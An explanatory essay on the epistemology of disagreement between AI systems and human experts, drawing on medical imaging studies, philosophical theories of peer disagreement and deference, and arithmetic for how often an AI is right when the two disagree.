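# When an AI conclusion contradicts the consensus of human experts

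## What it means for an AI to contradict the experts

Doctors, forecasters and scientists now work alongside artificial intelligence (AI) systems that draw conclusions about the same questions they do. Sometimes the specialists reject a system's conclusion, and whoever relies on the answer has to decide which conclusion to believe and what to do. Philosophers treat the question of what to believe as part of the epistemology of disagreement, the study of how a person should respond when they learn that someone else holds a different view. Many of the recorded disagreements between specialists and AI systems come from medicine.

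*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a physician and an AI system examining the same patient's CT scan. The physician judges the scan normal, but the AI system detects an abnormality. What should the patient, a second doctor, or the hospital that runs the system believe?

AI software has contradicted radiologists many times in Germany's breast-screening programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using AI-supported software. (Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.) An alert appeared if the radiologist called the images unsuspicious but the AI had rated them highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233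 alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 cancer diagnoses followed. That is at least 9 cancers per 100 alerts, since any cancers behind rejected alerts weren't counted. The rate in the whole group was 6.4 per 1,000. So a woman whose mammogram triggers an alert probably does not have cancer, but her chance of having it is about 14 times the average.

A second doctor helps most if she looks at the images before she hears what the first doctor or the AI concluded. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* reports 24 brain bleeds, among 3,902 examinations, that the first radiologist missed and an algorithm flagged. The second radiologist found 16 of them but missed 8, so a second "normal" reading does not rule out a bleed that an AI has flagged. All 24 were real bleeds, so these figures don't show how many AI flags are false alarms.

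The hospital needs to count its own cases, which neither the patient nor the doctor can easily do, because counts from elsewhere disagree on whether the AI or the radiologist is usually right when they differ. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI output differed from the radiologist's report on 546 of 650 scans, and the specialist who reviewed the differences backed the original report in all but two. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, the AI flagged a lung clot on 17 heart scans whose reports seemed to mention none. A second reading confirmed the clot in 12, but two of those were in the reports after all, so the radiologists had missed 10.

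### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | The probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1 | A patient who sees one chance in ten of a tumour has a credence of 0.1 |
| Epistemic peer | Someone as likely as you to be right on a question, judged before the disagreement came to light | A colleague who has made as many mistakes on such scans as you have |
| Epistemic superior | Someone or something more likely than you to be right on a question, judged in the same way | A weather forecaster, for a layperson who wonders about tomorrow's rain |
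| Disputed case | A case on which the AI and the experts, judging independently, give different answers | A mammogram that a radiologist calls clear and an AI, working separately, rates suspicious |
| Ground truth | The answer that a study uses to score both sides, and the method that established it | The result of a biopsy |
| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right | Rain falls on 60 of the 100 days that had a 60% forecast |

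The word "peer" is ambiguous. Suppose a radiologist considers a colleague exactly as reliable as herself, and then sees a clot that no competent reader could overlook. She can still consider him equally reliable while expecting that, if he denied this clot, he would be the one in error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) would call him her "likelihood" peer but not her "conditional" peer. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses only the conditional sense, which he grants is nonstandard. On his definition, you count someone as a peer on a claim if you think that, supposing the two of you disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken. This definition is useful because it focuses on the disputed cases, whereas an overall score mostly reflects easy cases on which both sides agree.

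Whether an AI is an epistemic superior depends on whom it is compared with. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) treats authority as relative to a particular person, domain, and time. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI tools for detecting brain bleeds were right on 90.1% of scans, while radiologists who could consult those tools were right on 99.5%. Such a tool is epistemically superior to the patient but inferior to the radiologist, so the two can reasonably respond differently when it flags a scan.

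### Three kinds of AI conclusion

Saying that an AI "disagrees" need not imply that it has opinions. Pozzi and colleagues mean only that the system's output differs from the course the clinician prefers. It is also unnecessary to settle whether an AI is an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI can be a source of authority without being called an expert, and that "instrument" and "expert" may not be mutually exclusive. For someone facing a dispute, the system's track record and the reasons given for its conclusion matter more in practice.

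A specialised predictor does one job. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, describe a system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Its developers trained it on more than 15,000 scans annotated by experts. For each new scan it returns a yes or a no, and with each yes a heat map over the suspicious region. Because it always answers the same question, anyone who knows the correct answers can count its errors. In a meta-analysis they cite, networks of this type had a sensitivity of 0.88 (they flag 88 of every 100 scans that contain a clot) and a specificity of 0.86 (they clear 86 of every 100 that do not). That is a good record, though it holds only for the kind of scans used to measure it. A heat map shows where the system found something, but a doctor who defers to it may not know which features weighed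 most, as Lange points out. A bare yes also comes with no stated confidence, so there is no calibration to check.

The same hospital data show why the definition of a disputed case requires the human and AI conclusions to be independent. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the system's alarms and 97% of its all-clears, but the alert was already on the screen when they gave their diagnosis. They rejected 30% of alarms in the first year and 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether the radiologists had learned when to trust the system or had started deferring to it. Either way, the fall is weak evidence of how often radiologists would have disagreed with the system if they had not seen its alerts.

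A general language model, such as GPT or Claude, will answer almost any question in prose. It has a track record across many kinds of question but may have none on the one in dispute, and averages can mislead. *CheXthought* (2026) compared radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with those of three models: GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5, which was built for medicine. Across all findings, the models differed from radiologists about as often as radiologists differed from one another (32.3% and 31.8% of the time, though the second figure comes from a different set of images). But on whether an X-ray shows nothing wrong, the question in the opening example, models differed from radiologists 44.1% of the time, while radiologists differed from one another only 26.4% of the time.

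A language model supplies plenty of reasons for its conclusions, and these help to the extent that somebody checks them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. The stated reasons may also leave out some influences on the answer. Lange notes, for example, that a language model's choice in a multiple-choice test can depend on the order of the options.

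Proofs and designs are different because the conclusion comes with a way to test it. If a mathematician believes that 8,633 is prime and an AI system replies that it equals 89 times 97, anyone can settle the dispute with a calculator, regardless of the system's record. Real proofs take longer to check because specialists or a proof-checking program must go through every step, and someone must confirm that the statement proved is the one people cared about. The AI result on the unit distance problem in geometry is an example. A molecule or circuit can be checked by building it and trying it out, but this shows only how it behaves under the conditions of the trial.

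### Four things that go by the name of consensus

In the opening example, the AI contradicts one physician, and one physician is not a consensus. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* lists 25 neck scans on which two radiologists disagreed about whether there was a fracture. Measured against the reference standard, one radiologist was right on 12 scans, the other on 13, and the AI on 15. The radiologists' scores had to average half because they gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. Still, on those scans, a patient who sided with one radiologist against the AI would have been relying on someone who was right only about half the time.

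Independent agreement among many specialists is much stronger evidence. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and the radiologists were right on 76 of them. The strength of such evidence depends on whether each reader reached the conclusion independently. When the radiologists in that study used the AI, their agreement with one another rose from 0.52 to 0.74 on the study's index. Sharing an aid can make readers agree more without adding independent readings of the image.

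Full agreement can also be scarce. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) examines a test set of 500 chest X-ray samples that five radiologists labelled independently. All five saw atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 32 samples, and all five ruled it out in 200. They disagreed on the rest, which made up more than half the set. A researcher who requires all five votes will therefore score the same AI against different answers than one who requires only three. The German screening programme handles disagreement through discussion. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either is suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist and reach a consensus after hearing each other's views.

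An official guideline is a recommendation for a class of patients, and it already reflects a judgment about how the benefits compare with the harms. Some guidelines are binding, including the national one that the German programme follows. Others leave the decision to the physician, as Pozzi and colleagues say of guidelines on very small lung clots, where the evidence is mixed. An AI system that departs from a guideline may be using different facts, weighing the same facts differently, or responding to something about the individual patient that the guideline doesn't address.

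Researchers train and score AI systems against an answer key, a list of "correct" labels that can have a weaker basis than the expert opinion it is often taken for. For two of the best-known chest X-ray collections, an automated labeller produced the labels, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) checked a sample against two radiologists. In 40 of the 47 cases of expert disagreement with the key, one radiologist accepted the label and the other saw no finding or could not make it out. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT* (2026) compared the language model GPT-5.4's labels with the key of another collection and had radiologists adjudicate the differences. They sided with the model on 72 of 100 disputed labels of various kinds, and on 91 of 100 that concerned enlarged lymph nodes. This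 is evidence that a good share of an AI's "errors" against such a key can be errors in the key, though not that the model reads scans well, since its task was to classify written reports.

Even a careful reference standard may measure something slightly different from what the patient wants to know. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial in which the AI and the radiology report differed on 30.3% of 93,326 chest X-rays. Expert review served as the ground truth, so the AI was scored on its agreement with the reviewers rather than on whether patients had cancer. The reviewers scored 11,284 of the AI's "opacity" findings (pale patches on the image) as false positives, but doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 107 of those cases. The reviewers may still have been right about the images, since a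 tumour may have grown later or been elsewhere in the lung.

### Facts, forecasts and decisions

In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the stomach. The physician suspects the stomach and recommends outpatient follow-up. The hospital's AI flags a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission. The case involves three separate disagreements.

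The cause of the patient's current symptoms is a question of fact that already has an answer, which further tests may find. Whether the patient will have a cardiac event in the coming weeks is a forecast. Nobody can score it until the weeks have passed, and even then one outcome proves little about a stated probability, because an event with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. Treatment makes the forecast harder to score, because if the hospital admits the patient and no event occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the admission may have prevented the event. Whether to admit the patient is a decision that depends on the cause, the forecast, and how bad a missed heart attack is compared with an unnecessary stay.

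In a hypothetical case from Pozzi and colleagues, an AI system and a physician agree on the diagnosis but not the treatment. A 75-year-old woman with a history of stomach bleeding has a small clot in her lung. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr Parker, prefers close monitoring without treatment. They differ partly in their evidence, since Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard her worries about bleeding, and partly in how much weight they give to the earlier bleed. The rest of the disagreement is about values, since both options are cautious, with blood thinners guarding against the danger of the clot and monitoring avoiding the risks of treatment.

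No accuracy score can settle the part of the dispute that is about values. Even if a system predicted clots and bleeds perfectly, the patient could still ask which risk she would rather run. Accuracy still matters, because how likely the clot is to grow and how likely the drug is to cause a bleed are factual questions, and the party with the better record on them deserves more weight. Calling the whole dispute a clash of values would wrongly excuse poor forecasting.

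### Believing the AI and acting on its advice

A person can suspend judgement about a claim, but there is no equivalent for an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor, Laksha, who cannot tell whether surgery or continued medication is better for her patient. She can reasonably have no opinion about which is better, but she still has to follow some course of treatment, because every day she spends deliberating is a day without surgery.

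It can also be right to act on a conclusion that is probably false, when one kind of error is much worse than the other. In the German programme about 9 alerts in 100 led to a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist facing an alert should usually believe that the woman does not have cancer. It can still be right to call her back. Suppose that a recall would find the cancer if there is one, and would otherwise cause only worry and a few more tests. With 9 cancers for every 91 false alarms, recalling every woman with an alert is the better policy for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than about ten times as bad as a needless recall. But nobody would start chemotherapy on a 9% chance of cancer. The radiologists in the study acted roughly in line with this reasoning. Fewer than one in five of the alerts they accepted led to a cancer diagnosis, and accepting an alert committed them only to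 a further look.

A person can also believe an AI's conclusion without acting on it. Dr Parker believes the AI about the clot but declines to treat it. A hospital might think its AI system is right more often than its radiologists and still require a human signature on every report, because someone has to be accountable to the patient. Clinical ethicists disagree about whether a doctor should defer to an AI that contradicts her, overrule it or ask a colleague. These are all rules for action, and she can follow any of them without deciding who is right.

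## Holding firm or giving ground: what theories of disagreement advise

Philosophers who study how disagreement should affect belief often start with a restaurant bill. In Christensen's version (*Epistemology of Disagreement*, 2007), you have eaten with four other people. You can all see the total, and you agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, while your friend gets $45, and you are both highly confident. The two of you have done this many times and usually agree, and when you don't, she is right as often as you are. Neither of you is unusually tired or has drunk more than the other.

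Christensen thinks you should lose confidence in $43 and gain confidence in $45 until you give the two figures roughly equal credence. This is the conciliatory view, on which learning of a disagreement should move your credence toward the other party's. Elga defends a strict version, the equal weight view, on which you give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. The argument for it is simple. You have excellent evidence that somebody slipped and no evidence about who it was. (You should also get out a calculator, but the question is what to believe until someone does.)

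Christensen uses a case of two doctors to argue that calling both sides of a disagreement reasonable does not settle it. The doctors have studied the same patient and the same records. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data better. The first doctor gives the simpler theory a 65% chance, and her colleague gives it 35%. The theories call for incompatible treatments, and the treatment for the simpler one is excruciating. If the first doctor admits that her colleague's way of weighing the evidence is as good as her own, she has no good answer to a patient who asks why he should suffer because of her weighing rather than be treated according to her colleague's. She has to move toward her colleague's estimate or say that her colleague weighed the evidence badly.

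### The case for holding firm

Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defends the steadfast view. He argues that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself make your belief any less reasonable.

Kelly's strongest argument is in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010). On the equal weight view, the credence you ought to have depends only on how opinion is distributed. Suppose two people carelessly assess weak evidence for a claim, and one becomes 90% sure of it and the other 80%. If they meet at 85%, both are reasonable on the equal weight view, although the evidence did not support anything near 85%. Kelly also objects that, under this view, the person who did the sum correctly is treated exactly like the person who got it wrong.

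Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, is that what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and everybody's opinions about it. The bill itself supports a diner who divided correctly, so she may revise her view less than a diner who didn't. But opinions still count, and enough independent ones could outweigh even a correct calculation. Kelly accepts that opinions sometimes count for as much as Elga thinks. For example, if two people disagree about which horse won a race, both should suspend judgement until more evidence turns up.

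The total evidence view is hard to apply during a disagreement, because the diner who added the bill wrongly also thinks it supports her answer. If both diners try to give the original evidence its proper weight, both will keep their answers, and at least one will be wrong. Kelly may well be right about which diner was more reasonable in hindsight, but his view is much less useful to a diner who wants to know whether she made the mistake. The two views may differ little in practice anyway, since Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that their moderate forms converge.

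Elga himself acknowledges some of conciliation's drawbacks. Your peers hold a wide range of positions on any tricky question, so giving all those positions equal weight could leave you with no convictions on politics, philosophy or contested science. And if you have 99 peers, your own careful study of the question counts for only one part in a hundred, which sounds insulting. But it is hard to say why it should count for more unless you have reason to think that you are better than the others or that they copied one another.

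The equal weight view also seems to undermine itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that many capable philosophers reject the view, so anyone who accepts it ought to become less confident in it. This is a good reason not to be certain of the general theory, but a much weaker reason to doubt the verdict about the restaurant, which is more secure than any theory that explains it.

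### Judging the other party fairly

The diner who holds firm needs a reason to discount her friend's view. Christensen quotes a blunt one from the philosopher Richard Foley, who holds that when someone disagrees with me, "by my lights, the person has become unreliable."

Elga has a good argument against giving your own side extra weight in this way. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, retells it with two equally good copy-editors who correct the same long series of articles. Suppose you are one of the editors, you are 70% confident that you are right each time you disagree, and nobody ever checks. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70. If you treat the cases as independent, you should be more than 99.9% sure that you were right in most of them and so have the better record, even though your only basis for this is the extra confidence you gave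 yourself each time.

The independence principle blocks this reasoning. Under this principle, your reasons for discounting someone's opinion must not rely on the reasoning in dispute. You may discount her arithmetic tonight because she has had four glasses of wine, but not because she got $45 and you think the answer is $43. Without this restriction, as *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin, 2025) illustrates, a mathematics undergraduate could dismiss two professors who hold Fields Medals, the most famous prize in the subject, because they disagree with him.

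The best objection to the principle is Kelly's, which concerns outlandish claims. In Justin's version, Max tells Rory, an editor, that the Black Death never happened. Max normally knows as much about history as Rory does. Surely she can dismiss his claim, but her best reason for doing so is her overwhelming evidence that the Black Death did happen, and the principle seems to rule out that reason.

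Christensen replies that Rory has other reasons. Educated people hardly ever make honest mistakes about whether the Black Death happened, so Max is probably joking, lying, drugged or paying off a lost bet. Justin would instead narrow the principle so that it excludes only the reasoning that the disagreement directly puts in question. Christensen's reply works well for people but badly for an AI system, because it depends on knowing the usual causes of absurd statements. A radiologist can't explain software's output by the causes that apply to people, such as joking or being drugged.

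### Elga's rule

The name "equal weight" suggests that you should always meet the other party halfway. Elga's general rule is more flexible. As Wilson, in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, quotes it, your probability that you are right, once you learn that an adviser disagrees, should equal your prior conditional probability that you would be right. "Prior" means before you thought the question through and before you heard the adviser's answer. "Conditional" means given whatever you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. If R is the claim that you are right, C is those circumstances, and P is your earlier probabilities, then

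new credence in R = P(R | C).

Under this rule, you move to the halfway point only when you disagree with a peer in ordinary circumstances. Before dinner, you would have said that you and the friend who says $45 were equally likely to be right in a disagreement like this, so the two figures get equal credence. Now suppose you expect a dry day and a professional forecaster is confident of rain. If you would have said beforehand that you would be right in one such disagreement in twenty, your credence that you are right should fall to 5%. If you disagreed with a small child, it might stay at 95%.

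Conciliating with an AI can mean changing one's view only slightly. In the German breast-screening programme, there were about 9 cancers per 100 AI alerts. A radiologist who knows only that an alert appeared can give the AI exactly the weight its record justifies and still think it is probably wrong.

Elga's rule doesn't specify how good any particular adviser is. He says he has no substantive answer to that question, which he calls huge and domain-specific. To apply the rule to an AI system, someone has to work out how often the system has been right in past disputed cases.

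### The absurd bill

If the whole table owes $215 including the tip, and your friend says each person's share is $450, should you now revise your answer toward hers?

Suppose someone had asked you before dinner, "If your friend names a share larger than the total, and you have checked the total, which of you will be right?" You would have said that you would be, almost certainly. Under the rule, that answer sets your credence now at, say, 99%, with the rest covering the chance that you misread the total. This doesn't give your own view extra weight, because your friend could have dismissed your answer in the same way if you had announced $450. She can remain your peer in general even though you are nearly sure she is wrong tonight.

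This also respects the independence principle, because your objection relies on a fact you both already accepted, that no share can exceed the whole, and not on the disputed division of the bill. You have no such independent reason to reject $45, since your only objection is that it differs from your own answer of $43.

Elga makes a similar point about experts. He will expect snow if his weather forecaster is confident of it, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she is crazy.

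We may lower our estimate of an AI's reliability because of a strange answer when we could have listed that kind of strangeness beforehand as a sign of error. If a system's heat map highlights a region outside the patient's body, or its probabilities for rival diagnoses add up to 140%, or it cites a paper that doesn't exist, the experts can mark it down without relying on their own answer to the disputed question. But saying "no competent reader would call this scan abnormal, so the system is incompetent" begs the question, because it uses the disputed reading to grade the system. Weatherson, though a critic of the equal weight view, agrees that the view would become trivial if we refused to count as a peer anyone who rejects reasoning we find compelling.

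The hard cases lie in between. Suppose an AI predicts that two drugs will interact, and established pharmacology says they won't. The experts may use the pharmacology against the AI if the argument is about one patient's symptoms, because both sides accept the pharmacology. If the argument is about whether the pharmacology is correct, they may not use it, or at least not without re-examining the evidence for it. Many disputes between an AI and a consensus are of this second kind.

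Without settling the pharmacology first, experts can check how many earlier outputs that struck them as equally strange turned out to be right. If nearly all of them were mistakes, strangeness is good evidence of another mistake, but it is much weaker evidence if a third were right. Counting matters more for AI than for people because AI lacks the usual human warning signs. Lange points out that AI systems do not show hesitation or self-doubt. A system that knows more than the experts is also bound to give some correct answers that look strange to them, so experts who always treat strangeness as a sign of error will reject the answers they could have learned the most from.

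### What to believe and what to work on

Scientists often ignore the conciliatory advice. Cocchiaro and Trpin discuss a dispute from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic between Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led the response team at Imperial College London. They disagreed about how deadly the virus was and whether strict measures would make much difference to deaths in the long run. Neither moved toward the other's view, although they had roughly the same data and comparable credentials.

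Cocchiaro and Trpin argue that each man was under pressure to conciliate, but that science as a whole may still benefit when people like them refuse. Researchers who stick to rival theories keep several lines of research alive and stop a field from settling too early on a mistake. The benefit is greatest when more evidence is on its way and smaller when the question is a simple matter of fact. Refusing to conciliate can also do harm when the scientists are advising governments. Cocchiaro and Trpin cite studies which found that stricter measures in Sweden would have significantly reduced the harm to people.

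Justin, Šešelja and colleagues tested the idea with a computer simulation in *The Mix Matters*. Groups of 3 to 12 simulated scientists choose between two slot machines, which stand for rival hypotheses. One machine pays out with probability 0.501 and the other with 0.500, and the scientists don't know which is which. In each round, every scientist picks a machine, tries it 1,000 times and shares the results with the group. Steadfast scientists then keep their own estimates, while conciliatory scientists replace theirs with the group average. A run succeeds if, after 10,000 rounds, everyone has settled on the better machine.

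When all the scientists played whichever machine they currently thought better, the conciliatory groups did significantly worse. After averaging, they all agreed and so played the same machine. If an unlucky early round made the worse machine look better, they all switched to it and stopped collecting data on the other one, so they were unlikely to discover the mistake.

The researchers then gave each scientist a 0.5% chance per round of trying the machine she thought worse, and the gap between the groups disappeared. In another variant, scientists waited before switching machines. The steadfast groups still did better with a 10-round wait, but the difference was small with a 50-round wait (95.7% success against 93.1% for groups of ten).

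Stubborn belief helped in the simulation only because it kept people testing different things, and a group can get that benefit in other ways. We can't infer from a simulation with two slot machines how large the effect is in a real laboratory, where people don't share all their data and rarely choose between just two options. But the simulation relies on a sound distinction between what a scientist should believe and what she should work on. If an AI system rejects a biologist's hypothesis, she might reasonably lower her credence in it from 70% to 30% and still spend the next year testing it, especially if everyone else is testing the alternative. She can also test the AI's hypothesis without believing it. The danger in the simulation, that everyone collects the same data, seems worse if a whole field consults the same AI system, although the simulation included no such adviser.

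### Is an AI a party to the disagreement?

It may seem odd to apply theories of disagreement to software, since we don't say we disagree with bathroom scales when they show more than we expected. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, criticizes the popular argument that a layperson should trust an AI system as she trusts a human expert because both are "black boxes" to her. Majszak and Sartori wrote their defence of AI as a possible source of authority in reply to Boisseau. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions.

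Part of this dispute is about what counts as an expert. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition, which requires an extensive fund of knowledge, meaning true beliefs, and the skill to apply it to new questions. An AI can meet this definition only if it has beliefs. Lackey also mentions a looser standard, under which reliably giving true testimony may be enough. A doctor whose diagnoses are reliable, but who doubts them out of modesty, would meet this standard, and some AI systems might too.

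You can apply Elga's rule without settling this, because it also works for bathroom scales. The rule asks you to consider how likely you thought it was, before weighing yourself, that your guess would be right if the scales differed from it by ten kilos.

The evidence each side has seen matters more. If a radiologist and an AI have examined the same scan and reached opposite answers, at least one of them has misread it, so she has a reason to doubt her own reading. If the AI also had blood results that she has never seen, its output gives her new evidence, much as a laboratory report would, and perhaps neither of them made a mistake.

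Duede argues that a good track record, whether of deep learning in general or of one particular model, cannot by itself justify believing that the model is reliable. That seems too strong when the disputed case closely resembles the recorded ones, but it is a fair warning when the case is different and nobody knows which differences affect the model's conclusions.

### Deferring to a superior

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we should defer whenever feasible to a future superintelligence, an AI better than every human expert. His principle of epistemic deference rests on the premise that such an AI would be more likely than we are to hold true beliefs on most topics.

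If the AI really is superior, Elga's rule gives much the same advice as Bostrom's principle, because you would have thought beforehand that you were very unlikely to be right in a disagreement with it. But this agreement depends almost entirely on the AI's superiority, and in a present-day dispute people are usually arguing partly about whether the AI is superior on the question at hand. Bostrom's principle also concerns the system's beliefs, while users see only its outputs. And Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable even toward excellent advisers, because you should be less than certain of your ability to pick them.

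Deferring to someone's judgement also doesn't mean copying their answer when you know something they don't. Elga imagines a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should adopt the probability she would have if she knew. He calls an adviser whom you treat in this way a guru, and writes the condition as

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X),

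where H is the claim, P′ is the adviser's probabilities and X is your extra information. With a human adviser you often have to guess at the right-hand side. With an AI system you can sometimes enter the extra information and run it again.

Some philosophers hold that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons altogether, but Lackey objects that someone who has set all her reasons aside has no way to notice that the authority's advice is outrageous. Lange's total evidence account of deference to AI avoids this problem. (It is a separate theory from Kelly's view of the same name.) Lange treats the output of an AI authority as a weighty reason to add to the user's other reasons. The user defers by default, but withholds or revisits deference under any of four conditions:

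- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- **Reliability undermining.** There is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making the same errors.
- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

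These conditions are sensible for a doctor working alone with a well-tested system. But Lange's exception for conflicting authorities is a problem when the AI contradicts an expert consensus, which is the best human authority on most questions. If the consensus counts as comparably reliable, the exception applies in every such dispute, and the user should never simply defer to the AI, even if it is usually right when it contradicts the consensus.

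The same reasoning also counts against deferring to the experts. If a comparably reliable AI disagrees with the consensus, a patient who would normally defer to the consensus has an equally good reason to hesitate. If she defers to neither, she has to rely on her own reading of the CT scan, which is worthless.

Whether two sources are "comparably reliable" should be judged strictly, by their record in the cases where they disagree. In the study of children's fractures, the radiologists were usually right when at least five of them contradicted the AI. The AI was not comparably reliable in those cases, so a parent should have gone on believing the radiologists. By the same reasoning, she should have believed the AI if it had usually been right. The condition gives her a reason to withhold deference from both sides only when the record is close to even or nobody has kept one. Even then, "revisits"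 is better advice than "withholds", because a second look at the case is usually more useful than refusing to take either side.

Lange himself thinks that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities, and that narrowly focused medical imaging systems come closest.

### A layperson between two experts

The parent in that example needed somebody else's count of who had been right. Without one, she could consider the five kinds of evidence that Goldman suggested for a novice choosing between rival experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001): the rivals' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what people who assess experts think of them, the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

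Most of these ways of judging between rival experts become weaker when one of the rivals is an AI. A layperson can rarely check a technical argument, so she tends to judge how well each side presents and defends it, and language models are very good at sounding convincing. Agreement among ten copies of the same model is little better evidence than one answer. Benchmarks and regulatory approvals provide some assessment of the AI, but they may not cover her question. The AI has no career interests that could bias its answer, but the company that sells it has an interest in its reputation.

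Lackey is more hopeful about laypeople. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers whose testimony we weigh, and she points out that even if you can't tell which of two experts is more reliable, you can tell which one explains the issues clearly, listens well and stays open-minded. This is good advice for choosing a hospital's ethics consultant, one of her examples, but it is risky for choosing between a doctor and a chatbot, because a chatbot can be patient, clear and attentive while being wrong. Lackey also requires advisers to be reliable, but a layperson can't tell whether they are.

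The remaining evidence is the track record, which a layperson can check more easily than she might think. In Goldman's example, she can't follow an astronomer's calculations for an eclipse, but she can see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day.

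## How often the AI is right when it disagrees

A layperson who looks up an AI system's record will usually find its overall accuracy, but in a dispute she needs its accuracy conditional on disagreement, which is the share of disputed cases in which the AI is right. For yes-or-no questions, she can calculate this from the AI's accuracy (a), the experts' accuracy (e) and the disagreement rate (d), the share of all questions on which the two sides give different answers.

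When two parties give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let x be the share of all questions on which only the AI is right, and y the share on which only the expert is right. Then x + y = d. On the questions where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the whole difference in accuracy comes from the disputes, and x − y = a − e. Adding the two equations gives x = (d + a − e)/2, and dividing by d gives

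share of disputes in which the AI is right = 1/2 + (a − e)/(2d).

The derivation doesn't assume that the AI and the experts err independently. Correlated errors change the result only by changing d. The three figures must come from the same set of questions. e can be the accuracy of one expert or of a panel's majority verdict.

If an AI is right 95% of the time, an expert is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, then only the AI is right on 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of questions, and only the expert is right on 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. They disagree on 14% of questions, and the AI is right in 68% of those disputes. If they have the same accuracies but often make the same mistakes, so that they disagree on only 6% of questions, the AI is right in 92% of disputes.

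### Why rare dissent counts for more

Over 1,000 questions, this AI gets 50 more answers right than the expert, so it has to be right in 50 more disputes than she is. If there are 140 disputes, the AI is right in 95 and the expert in 45. If there are only 60, the AI is right in 55 and the expert in 5. Because the lead stays at 50, the AI is right in a smaller share of disputes when there are more of them.

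This is why disagreement from a more accurate system is stronger evidence when the system rarely disagrees. By the same arithmetic, if the AI were five percentage points less accurate than the expert and they disagreed on 60 of 1,000 questions, the AI would be right on only 5 of those 60.

Knowing whether an AI or the experts are more accurate overall can tell you very little about who is right when they disagree, unless you also know how often they disagree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which could disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%. The better classifier is right in every dispute if they disagree on 1% of cases, but in only 10 out of 19 disputes, just over half, if they disagree on 19%.

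When an AI and human experts rarely disagree, their agreement is less reassuring. In the example with 140 disputes, both sides are wrong on 5 of the 860 questions where they agree, or about 0.6%. With 60 disputes, both are wrong on 45 of 940, or about 4.8%.

### Alarms and all-clears

The formula gives an average over all disputes, and the average can be badly misleading about the one in front of you. Suppose that 5% of patients have a disease. An AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and an expert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Their errors are independent among the sick and among the healthy. These are the disputes to expect among 10,000 patients, 500 of whom are sick:

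| Dispute | Patient is sick | Patient is healthy | AI is right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone raises an alarm | 90 | 466 | 16% |
| AI alone gives the all-clear | 40 | 181 | 82% |
| All disputes | 130 | 646 | 35% |

Someone who knew only the average would expect the AI to be right in about one in three disputes. It is right about one time in six when it alone raises an alarm, and more than about two times in three when it alone gives the all-clear.

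The main reason is that there are 19 healthy patients for every sick one. The AI raises false alarms for only 5% of healthy patients, but that is 475 of 9,500 people, and the expert correctly clears nearly all of them. The AI's lone alarms can be correct only for the 100 sick patients the expert misses. For the same reason, the expert's lone alarms are right only 18% of the time, so when a disease is rare and the two disagree, the one that says "healthy" is usually right.

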